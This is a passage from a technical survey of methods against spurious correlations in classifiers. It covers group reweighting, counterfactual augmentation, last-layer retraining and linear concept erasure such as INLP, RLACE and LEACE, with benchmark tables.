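The Group DRO figures were still used as a baseline in 2026. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists the same four numbers, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives 90.6% for Waterbirds, 89.3% for CelebA and 69.0% for CivilComments. The reported improvements from newer methods are modest. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports gains over Group DRO of 1.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA, 2.5 on CivilComments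 (with four groups) and 4.4 on MultiNLI.

JTT has performed less well. In *UNMASK*'s MultiNLI tests, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% with BERT and 70.1% with RoBERTa, compared with 62.1% and 71.3% for standard training. The worst group had only 87 examples, too few to rule out a difference of a few points, but the result agrees with that of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

### Invariant risk minimisation

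Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues built on their idea of stability across environments, changes the loss in another way. It looks for a representation Φ on which the same last layer w is the best possible one in every environment e:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. If the link between cows and grass varies from country to country, so does the best weight for grass, and a representation that includes grass should fail the condition. Enforcing the condition exactly is too hard for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed w at 1 and added a penalty on the slope of each environment's loss at that point:

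λ · Σₑ ‖∇Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖², with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

A slope of zero is a weaker condition than the original one, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows in a simple setting how the method can choose the wrong predictor. Large networks also cause the same difficulty as they do for Group DRO. Once a network fits every training example with high confidence, the loss and its slope are both close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses. Delzer and Bender note that standard training has sometimes matched or beaten specialised correction methods in independent benchmarks.

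### Examples edited by hand

Counterfactual augmentation creates new examples by editing existing ones, so it can give a group of 56 images variety that reweighting cannot. An editor can change the spurious cue and keep the label, for example by moving a duck from a lake to a forest, or change the core feature and the label and keep everything else.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) took the second approach with sentence pairs from SNLI. People revised either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis) to change the pair's label. When they revised only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared with different labels, so a classifier could no longer predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The accuracy of a classifier given only the hypotheses fell from 69% when trained on SNLI to 44% when retrained on the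 original and revised pairs together.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

These accuracies are for classifiers that were given both sentences. With the same number of training pairs, training on the revisions raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on the original pairs by about 4 points. It also gave higher accuracy on revised premises than training on 60 times as much ordinary data, though not on the other two tests. The test revisions came from the same kind of editing as the training revisions, so some of the gain may come from the classifiers learning how people edit.

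### Examples edited by machine

Hand-editing thousands of photographs is impractical, so researchers use image generators. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) directs the generator at a particular classifier's mistakes. Its first version, described in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), had people give feedback through a web page. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, extended the method. One round works as follows:

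1. For each training image, a generator makes small, realistic changes until the classifier assigns the image to another class.
2. A "teacher" compares the two images and decides whether the core feature really changed.
3. If it did, the new image gets the new label. If it did not, the image keeps its original label.
4. The new images join the training data, and the developer retrains the classifier.

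Suppose a CelebA classifier labels a woman "blond", and the generator changes the answer to "not blond" by turning her into a blond man. The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, so the image is added to the training data as a blond man, the rarest group. No one has to identify sex as the spurious cue beforehand. The written procedure in the 2025 paper adds only misleading images like this one, although the accompanying description includes both kinds.

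Bender and colleagues decide when to stop using "feedback accuracy", the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature changed. They use this measure because the validation images may contain the same cue as the training images.

The teacher can be a person, a program that uses an outline of the relevant object, or a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The last option makes experiments easy to repeat but requires unbiased data, which most developers lack. Bender and colleagues report that CFKD outperforms competing methods on five image datasets. A 2026 comparison by Delzer and Bender also favours CFKD, but both of them helped develop it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) identifies the generator's speed and image quality as the method's main constraints.

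*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also automates the search for the cue. A vision-language model lists keywords for every image, such as "water" or "forest". For each class, BiasEdit considers the keywords that make the class more likely and picks the one with the highest mutual information, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the class. At the usual Waterbirds proportions, knowing whether the background is water would reduce this uncertainty from 0.78 to 0.24 bits.

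An image editor that accepts written instructions makes two new versions of each image, one with only the cue changed and one with only the class changed. If the classifier predicts age and the cue is gender, the editor turns a photo of a young woman into one of a young man and another of an old woman. The classifier trains on the originals and both sets of edits.

Seo and colleagues tested this on data in which the cue matched the class in every training image, so there was no minority group to weight. Most of their networks started from random parameters, which makes the scores much lower than those on the standard benchmark. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with the unusual background rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on the others fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. Training on a random sample of the enlarged data, equal in size to the original set, lowered the mean of the two accuracies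 only from 74.9% to 74.1%, so the gain did not come from having more images. Generating new pictures from captions instead of editing the originals gave a mean of only 62.0%, probably because the captions lost details such as pose and camera angle.

These are the developers' own results. BiasEdit excludes the class name from its keywords, but other keywords may describe core features. If "webbed feet" had the highest mutual information with "waterbird", the statistics alone would not show that it is a core feature that should stay, so someone who knows the task still has to check the choice.

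A developer who already knows the spurious cue can skip searching for it and change the training data directly. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) sampled chest X-rays so that fluid around the lungs correlated with the patient's sex, then added one synthetic image per original, with the correlation reversed in the synthetic images. Classifiers trained on the enlarged data did better on an unbiased test set.

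### How much can be balanced?

Balancing the background does not correct for other cues, such as lighting or image quality. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups, so two classes and ten cues make 2,048 groups, while Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. Bender and colleagues raise this problem with methods that depend on group labels, and add that a handful of images cannot represent a whole group, however heavily they are weighted. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) demonstrated the second point by changing the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group, which notably reduced the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods. However, Sagawa and colleagues found in supplementary experiments that Group DRO could keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups were imperfectly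 specified.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argued in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a few cues in text data leaves the others in place, while balancing all of them would remove the information a classifier needs. For example, if a developer balances film reviews so that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative ones, the phrase "not amazing" will still predict a negative review. Balancing that phrase too would remove a correlation that exists because of what the words mean, and continuing with longer phrases would eventually leave nothing to learn from.

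The argument is strongest against the goal of making every word uninformative, which Gardner and colleagues proposed for difficult tests. A developer who balances only negation in MultiNLI, or only the background in Waterbirds, doesn't have that goal but must still decide which correlations are unlikely to hold when the classifier is used. Hand-edited examples avoid part of the dilemma because the editor changes the words that determine the label, and those words remain informative. The text the editor leaves unchanged then appears with more than one label, so it predicts the label less well, even if no one has identified it as a cue.

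## Retraining only the last layer

If a network has already learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight, a developer can replace only its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The new last layer is the same kind of probe they used to look for core features, but it now makes the predictions.

### The procedure

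1. Train the network in the standard way on all the training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the network, discard its last layer, and compute the representation z of every example in a held-out set that has group labels. Rescale each entry of z to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
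4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced draw, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are ten fits, and average their weights.

For draw j, which contains m examples, step 4 solves

(wⱼ, bⱼ) = argmin over w and b of (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(w · zᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The final weight vector is (1/10) Σⱼ wⱼ.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each draw has 532 images for 2,048 weights. A regression with more weights than examples can fit its data using features that match the labels by chance. The L1 penalty limits this by pushing many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Averaging helps because each draw leaves out most of the data. On CelebA, a draw uses 728 of the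 19,867 validation images, and one fit reached 85% while the average of three reached 88.6%.

### How the weight moves

Suppose the representation has only two entries, a bird feature c and a background feature s. Each is +1 when it indicates "waterbird" and −1 when it indicates "landbird". In the training data the classes are equally common, c is right for 90% of the images, s is right for 95%, and their errors are independent. The weights with the lowest average loss are then

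w_c = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
w_s = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

A waterbird in a forest scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75 before rounding, so the classifier answers "landbird". In a group-balanced set, the background is right only half of the time, and the best weights become

w_c = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
w_s = ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

The same bird now scores 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90 for "waterbird". The bird feature's share of the total weight has risen from 43% to 100%. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.05 would shrink w_c to 1.73 and leave w_s at zero.

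Retraining lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on images at the training proportions. The old weights were more accurate on these images because they gave the label that matched the background whenever the two features disagreed.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues reported these results in 2022. They used half of the validation set to choose λ and all of it for the final fit.

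| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR beat Group DRO or came within two points of it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was three points lower. Unlike Group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. But it also trains on validation examples, which most of the competing methods used only for choosing settings.

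### Backgrounds and texture on ImageNet

The same researchers tested DFR on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the nine broad classes and edited backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues. A last layer fitted to unedited photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones. Fitting the layer to images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on both sets and on objects pasted onto paintings. Accuracy on unedited photographs fell only slightly when the fit included them as well.

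Reliance on texture was harder to correct. The next table shows how often each network classified images by shape rather than texture when the two conflicted. "Stylised" images are photographs repainted by Geirhos and colleagues.

| Training | Shape chosen | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer retrained on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
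| Last layer retrained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

Retraining the last layer on both kinds of image did almost as well as training the whole network on both, but it scored far below the 81.4% of a network trained only on stylised images. The stylised set has 1.2 million images, so a lack of data for the last layer probably doesn't explain the gap. More likely, the ImageNet representation did not contain enough information about shape in a form that a linear layer could use.

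### Is the last layer sufficient?

The title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper says that retraining the last layer is sufficient for robustness. Their argument depends on three premises:

- Standard training produces a representation from which a linear layer can read the core feature.
- The errors on minority groups come from the weights in the last layer.
- Fitting new weights to balanced data corrects those errors.

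There is good evidence that large or pretrained networks learn the core feature on the standard benchmarks. Even some badly trained networks learn it. With one choice of settings, a Waterbirds network had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and a new last layer raised it to 88.0%. The premise fails when the network has too little data to learn from, as on Waterbirds without pretraining, or when pretraining did not supply the right features. ImageNet features that had never been fine-tuned on CelebA gave only 73.1% on that dataset. Better features also increase the accuracy that retraining the last layer can reach. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a newer pretrained network, ConvNeXt, in the standard way, and after DFR it reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

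Two findings are consistent with the problem lying in the last layer. Group DRO loses its advantage once every network is given a new last layer, and Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they retrained more of the network on the balanced data. Retraining the last block of layers lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 88.3% to 83.0%, and retraining every layer from scratch lowered it to 77.8%, though such datasets may be too small to fit so many parameters. This explanation fails when the network has combined the cue and the core feature in the same entries of the representation, which Ye, Zou and Zhang showed can happen with noisy labels.

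Retraining the last layer on balanced data works much better when the network has not already trained on the minority-group examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from data used to train the network, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 58.0%, only slightly above the 55.6% from standard training. When they withheld the minority groups from the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer, it was 66.5%. On CelebA, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0%. A likely reason is that a network partly memorises the minority examples it trains on, so its behaviour on them is no longer a good guide to how it will treat new ones.

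### Retraining with fewer group labels

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed the need for group labels when fitting the last layer. Their method, AFR, trains the network on 80% of the training data and fits the last layer to the other 20%. Each of those held-out examples gets a weight

μᵢ ∝ β(yᵢ) · e^(−γp̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β(yᵢ) is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 4, a bird whose correct class got a probability of 0.10 weighs 30 times as much as one of the same class that got 0.95. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so that the layer doesn't sacrifice the majority groups.

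At γ = 4.4, the four Waterbirds groups carried 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, close to an even split. AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, but only 82.0% on CelebA. In CelebA, the second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst, so giving more weight to poorly predicted images mostly adds weight to the larger group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the predictions and class labels, but it also failed to balance the groups. With true group-balanced weights, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86%.

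AFR still uses group labels to choose γ and the strength of the penalty, but it needs only a few. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly the full gain with about five labelled validation images, while DFR fitted to so few images did worse than standard training.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried the simpler approach of balancing only the classes in the held-out set. They also proposed selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), which picks the held-out examples where the finished network's predictions differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training, obtains their class labels, and adjusts the last layer on them. As few as 20 labels can be enough. The table gives the paper's worst-group accuracies. Its CivilComments column uses four groups, so it is not comparable with the 70.1% above.

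| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced standard training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The Waterbirds column overstates the benefit of balancing the classes, because the backgrounds in that validation set are already balanced within each class. SELF's results are more impressive on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the held-out data are as skewed as the training data. But SELF needs some group labels to choose its settings, and a version that picked examples at random did about as well on CivilComments (80.5%).

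Choosing examples by disagreement has an advantage over choosing them by an early network's mistakes, which is what Just Train Twice does. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so the network depended more on the cue later in training than it did early on. Choosing examples by the early network's mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8% on this dataset.

### A free lunch?

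LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data at random, trained a model on 95% of it, and fitted a class-balanced last layer to the remaining 5%. On every benchmark except MultiNLI, this beat class-balanced training on all the data, by up to 17 points, without additional labels. They called the improvement a "free lunch" and could not explain it, because both parts had the same group imbalance.

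*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first considered whether neural collapse explains why retraining the last layer works. In neural collapse, the representations of all the training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would determine where that point lies. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a new last layer trained on them could correct the bias. The measurements did not support this explanation, because collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of the four benchmarks.

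Hill and colleagues found strong evidence for a simpler explanation, which is that the gains come from better group balance in the held-out set. A new last layer helped greatly when that set was better balanced than the training set, but did not improve on standard training when the balance was the same. On this account, AFR and class balancing work because they balance the groups indirectly. A new last layer can also match the best class-balanced network even if the original network was trained on poorly balanced classes, which may explain some of the seemingly free improvement.

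The group sizes fit this explanation. Giving both classes equal weight in the CivilComments validation set raises the share of toxic comments that mention an identity from 6.5% to 29%, which is more than the 25% each of four equal groups would have. In CelebA, it raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to 3.0%. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, so class balancing has no effect. Class balancing came within two points of DFR on CivilComments but fell 13 points short on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer is therefore a way to use balanced data with little compute, and developers without group labels still need another way to approximate the balance.

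DFR scales every entry of the representation to the same variance before fitting the last layer. Whitening also removes the correlations between entries, and the later preprint *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) claims that this makes linear probes more robust.

### The cue stays in the representation

DFR reduces the weight on the cue, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel found in their artificial tasks, but it does not change the representation. A probe on a Waterbirds network's representation could therefore identify an image's background just as accurately after DFR as before.

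DFR makes the score less sensitive to the background by changing w, whereas concept erasure changes the representation so that the background can no longer be predicted from it. DFR is easy to reverse and cannot destroy information about the bird. But if someone later fits another last layer to skewed data, the classifier will rely on the background again. In the two-feature example, w_s would return to 2.94.

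## Erasing a concept with a linear projection

Most methods for concept erasure come from research on fairness in language models, where the concept was usually a person's gender, but they apply equally to other concepts, such as the background of a bird photograph. They use a projection, a linear map that flattens the representation space along one or more directions. Representations that differ only along those directions become identical.

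### When a concept counts as erased

Let z be the representation, and let a be 1 for examples that have the concept (a water background, say) and 0 for the others. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines z as linearly guarding the concept if, for every convex loss, such as cross-entropy, no predictor v · z + b has a lower average loss at predicting a than the best constant guess. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every entry of z has zero covariance with a.

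The proof goes through the averages of the two sets of examples. If a share p of the examples has the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the average representations with and without it, then

Cov(z, a) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

so zero covariance is the same thing as equal averages.

If the two sets of examples have the same average representation, any linear predictor has the same average score on both. With a convex loss, the average loss over each set is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality), so giving every example that score would do at least as well.

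Now suppose instead that a constant guess is the best possible under cross-entropy. The best constant assigns every example the probability p. At that point, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights v is

average of (p − a)z = −Cov(z, a)

If the covariance were not zero, a small change in v would lower the loss, and the constant guess would not be the best.

The theorem applies to loss but not to accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number, equal to +1 for 90% of the images with water and −9 for the rest, and to −1 for 90% of the images with land and +9 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet a threshold at 0 identifies the background in 90% of the images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that some linear scores can still rank examples by the concept when the averages are equal. It adds that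 the guarantee covers only the sample used to fit the projection. A probe at chance level on that sample is therefore no evidence about new data.

### The gender direction in word vectors

Early language systems represented each word by a fixed vector, with similar vectors for words that people use in similar ways. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for gender in these vectors by subtracting pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", then finding the main directions along which the differences lay. They removed those directions from words that should be neutral. For a single direction g of length 1, the edit is

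z → z − (g · z)g

They also moved neutral words to be equally far from male and female words. Before the edit, analogies generated from the vectors paired "midwife" with "doctor", which received ten judgements of "biased". After the edit, the analogies still paired "hostess" with "bartender", which received eight.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tested how much gender information remains after such edits. They took the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words, as measured along the he–she direction, and removed ten hand-picked directions, including he–she. A linear classifier could still separate the two sets with 80.7% accuracy. Since the labels were defined by the he–she direction, which had been removed, other directions must have carried much of the same information.

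### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal does not require anyone to choose directions. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the concept from the representation during training, while the main network learns to perform its task and make the adversary fail. If L_task is the loss on the task and L_adv is the adversary's loss, the two objectives are

adversary: minimise L_adv
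main network: minimise L_task − λL_adv

where λ sets how strongly the main network works against the adversary. In practice, a "gradient reversal" step between the two networks flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the main network.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied this to tweets. One task was to predict sentiment, with labels based on the emojis in each tweet, and another was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the author's race (inferred from dialect and location), gender and age. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that a guess about any of these attributes would be right half of the time.

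During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the attribute was gone. They then froze the main network and trained a new "attacker" with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
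| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. The main network was trained against one particular adversary, and a new adversary could detect information that the first had missed. On tweets held out from adversarial training, the new adversary recovered race from the sentiment network with 59.7% accuracy, higher than on the original tweets. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. With λ above 5, training on the main task became unstable.

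### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues combined the two ideas in iterative null-space projection (INLP). Like the word-vector edit, it projects out directions from a finished network's representations, but it learns those directions from labelled examples. The aim is a projection after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than always guessing its most common value. For a concept with two values, each round works as follows:

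1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the current representations, and call its weight vector v.
2. Replace every z by z − v(v · z)/(v · v), which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until none beats the majority guess or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

On the word vectors, 35 rounds of projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. After ten rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions.

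Each round removes one dimension, and INLP often needs dozens or hundreds of rounds because the direction a classifier uses is generally not the direction in which the averages differ. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 4, and the concept raises the average of both by the same amount. The difference in averages points along (1, 1). A least-squares classifier gives less weight to the noisier entry, so its weights point along (1, 0.25). Deleting that direction leaves about half of the difference in averages, which is enough for a second classifier to use. The second round deletes the only dimension left. Deleting (1, 1) at the start would have erased the concept and kept one dimension.

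Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The method erases a concept with a single projection along the difference between class averages. It removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, but INLP scored better on a standard test of gendered word associations.

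### A game between a predictor and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, returned to the idea of an adversary but limited what each side could do. One player chooses the weights v of a linear predictor, and the other chooses a projection P that deletes k directions:

minimise over v, maximise over P: Σᵢ ℓ(v · Pzᵢ, aᵢ)

For linear regression, they found the exact solution for P, which deletes the covariance between the representation and the concept. They had no such formula for classification. The set of projections is also awkward to search, because a direction is either deleted or kept and there is nothing in between. Their method, RLACE, therefore allows partial deletion during the search, with each direction multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. It repeats three steps:

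1. Adjust v slightly to lower the predictor's loss.
2. Adjust P slightly to raise that loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix that satisfies the constraints.

The user chooses k, the number of dimensions to remove. The smallest k that prevents the predictor from recovering the concept does the least damage to the representation. On word vectors, k = 1 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to nearly 50%, while INLP had not reduced it to chance after removing 20 dimensions. Removing between one and ten of the principal directions found by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method did not significantly change the accuracy.

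Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues also ran RLACE on the raw pixels of small greyscale CelebA portraits, where the effect of erasure is visible. For glasses, smiles, beards and other attributes, deleting one direction was enough to keep a linear classifier's accuracy within a percentage point of always guessing the majority class. When they erased "glasses", the edited portraits all appeared to have faint sunglasses. Erasure makes examples alike with respect to the concept, but does not necessarily remove the concept from them.

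### The closed form

The theorem of Belrose and colleagues makes the search unnecessary. A linear map erases the concept exactly when it sends the covariance vector c = Cov(z, a) to zero. Many maps do this, including Mean Projection, so they looked for the one that changes the representations least:

minimise the average of ‖r(z) − z‖², subject to Cov(r(z), a) = 0

The solution is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For a concept with two values it is

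r(z) = z − c [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the average representation and Σ is its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair. The notation cᵀu means the same as c · u. The fraction estimates how much of the concept a given z contains, in the way a least-squares regression would, and the formula subtracts that many copies of c. Fitting requires only μ, Σ and c, all of which come from simple averages over labelled examples.

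In the example with variances 1 and 4, both LEACE and Mean Projection subtract a multiple of (1, 1). Mean Projection weights the two entries equally when computing that multiple, so the noisier entry, with variance 4, has a large effect, and the average squared change is 2.5. LEACE gives the noisier entry a quarter of the other entry's weight, which reduces the average squared change to 1.6.

When the cue and the core feature are uncorrelated, LEACE removes only the cue. Suppose the first entry of z is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and all four groups are the same size. Then μ is (0, 0), both variances are 1 and the covariance between the entries is 0. With a = 1 for water, c is (0, 0.5), and the formula becomes

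r(z) = (z₁, z₂) − (0, 0.5) × 0.5z₂/0.25 = (z₁, 0)

The projection moves a waterbird in a forest from (1, −1) to (1, 0). In the earlier two-feature example, standard training produced last-layer weights of 2.20 for the bird and 2.94 for the background. With those weights, the image's score rises from about −0.75 to 2.20, the same score that retraining the last layer gave. Unlike retraining, the projection also prevents a last layer later fitted to skewed data from using the background, because the second entry is now 0 for every image.

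Belrose and colleagues report that LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE at removing gender from BERT's representations. It also deletes fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Edits this small can be applied at every layer of a language model. Some newer methods that try to remove nonlinear traces start with LEACE, including one variant in Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar's *MANCE* (2026).

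### Predicting professions from biographies

The usual test of these methods on a real task uses the Bias in Bios dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used 393,423 of them, 65% for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing. The task is to predict the profession, and gender is the spurious cue. A classifier that relies on gender will tend to predict the profession correctly more often for women in professions with many women, and more often for men in the others.

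For each profession y, the measure of this bias is the difference between two recognition rates:

gap(y) = share of women in y whom the classifier labels y − share of men in y whom it labels y

Researchers combine the 28 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The next table draws on three papers that all used BERT without fine-tuning. Their starting figures differ, so the two figures in each cell are best compared with each other.

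| Edit | Tested by | Profession accuracy | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 classifiers | Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, 100 directions | Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE, original last layer | Belrose and colleagues | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
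| LEACE, refitted last layer | Belrose and colleagues | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

RLACE reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 99.3% to 52.5%, about what always guessing the more common gender would give, and lowered accuracy in predicting professions by 0.3 points. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to do the same, and lowered profession accuracy by seven points. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues had first compressed the representations to 300 dimensions, so INLP removed about a third of them.

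The last two rows are the most useful for anyone correcting a classifier. With the original last layer, LEACE cut the gap by more than half. Refitting the layer recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but raised the gap to 0.158, only a fifth below its original value. The gap probably rose because the projection equalises men and women across the whole dataset but not within each profession. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had warned that gender might still be predictable within a single profession, such as nursing. In their experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession.

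The results were more discouraging when BERT was first fine-tuned on the task. RLACE lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.9% to 54.6% and left profession accuracy at 85.1%, but the gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues concluded that the link between predicting gender and treating men and women differently is not clear-cut. They also fine-tuned BERT with an adversary, as Elazar and Goldberg had done with their smaller networks. New classifiers then recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy, and the gap was no smaller.

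### From erasure to a corrected classifier

To use erasure against a spurious cue, a developer follows a procedure much like the one Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues set out for fair classification:

1. Train the network in the standard way and freeze everything before the last layer.
2. Compute the representations of a set of examples with cue labels, such as "land" or "water", and fit the projection to them.
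3. Apply the projection to every representation, during any further training and in use.
4. Keep the original last layer, or fit a new one to the projected representations.

Fitting LEACE or RLACE requires cue labels but no class labels, and applying the projection to new inputs requires no labels. The last layer should remain linear, because a nonlinear classifier may still recover the cue.

If the developer keeps the original last layer, the whole edit amounts to a change in its weights. Substituting LEACE's r(z) into the score w · z + b gives a new weight vector

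w′ = w − Σ⁻¹c (c · w)/(cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

with a matching change in the bias. This vector is at right angles to c, so images with water and images with land have the same average score on the fitting data. Deep Feature Reweighting also ends with a new weight vector, but it finds one by predicting the class on group-balanced examples. LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes the covariance with the cue, without checking what this does to the class.

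An experiment by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They again predicted sentiment from tweets, using a network pretrained to predict emojis. They varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment. In the most skewed version, 80% of positive tweets and 20% of negative ones were in African American English. They applied INLP to the network's last hidden layer and retrained the final linear layer. The gap here is the difference in recognition rates between the two dialects.

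| Positive tweets in African American English | Sentiment accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
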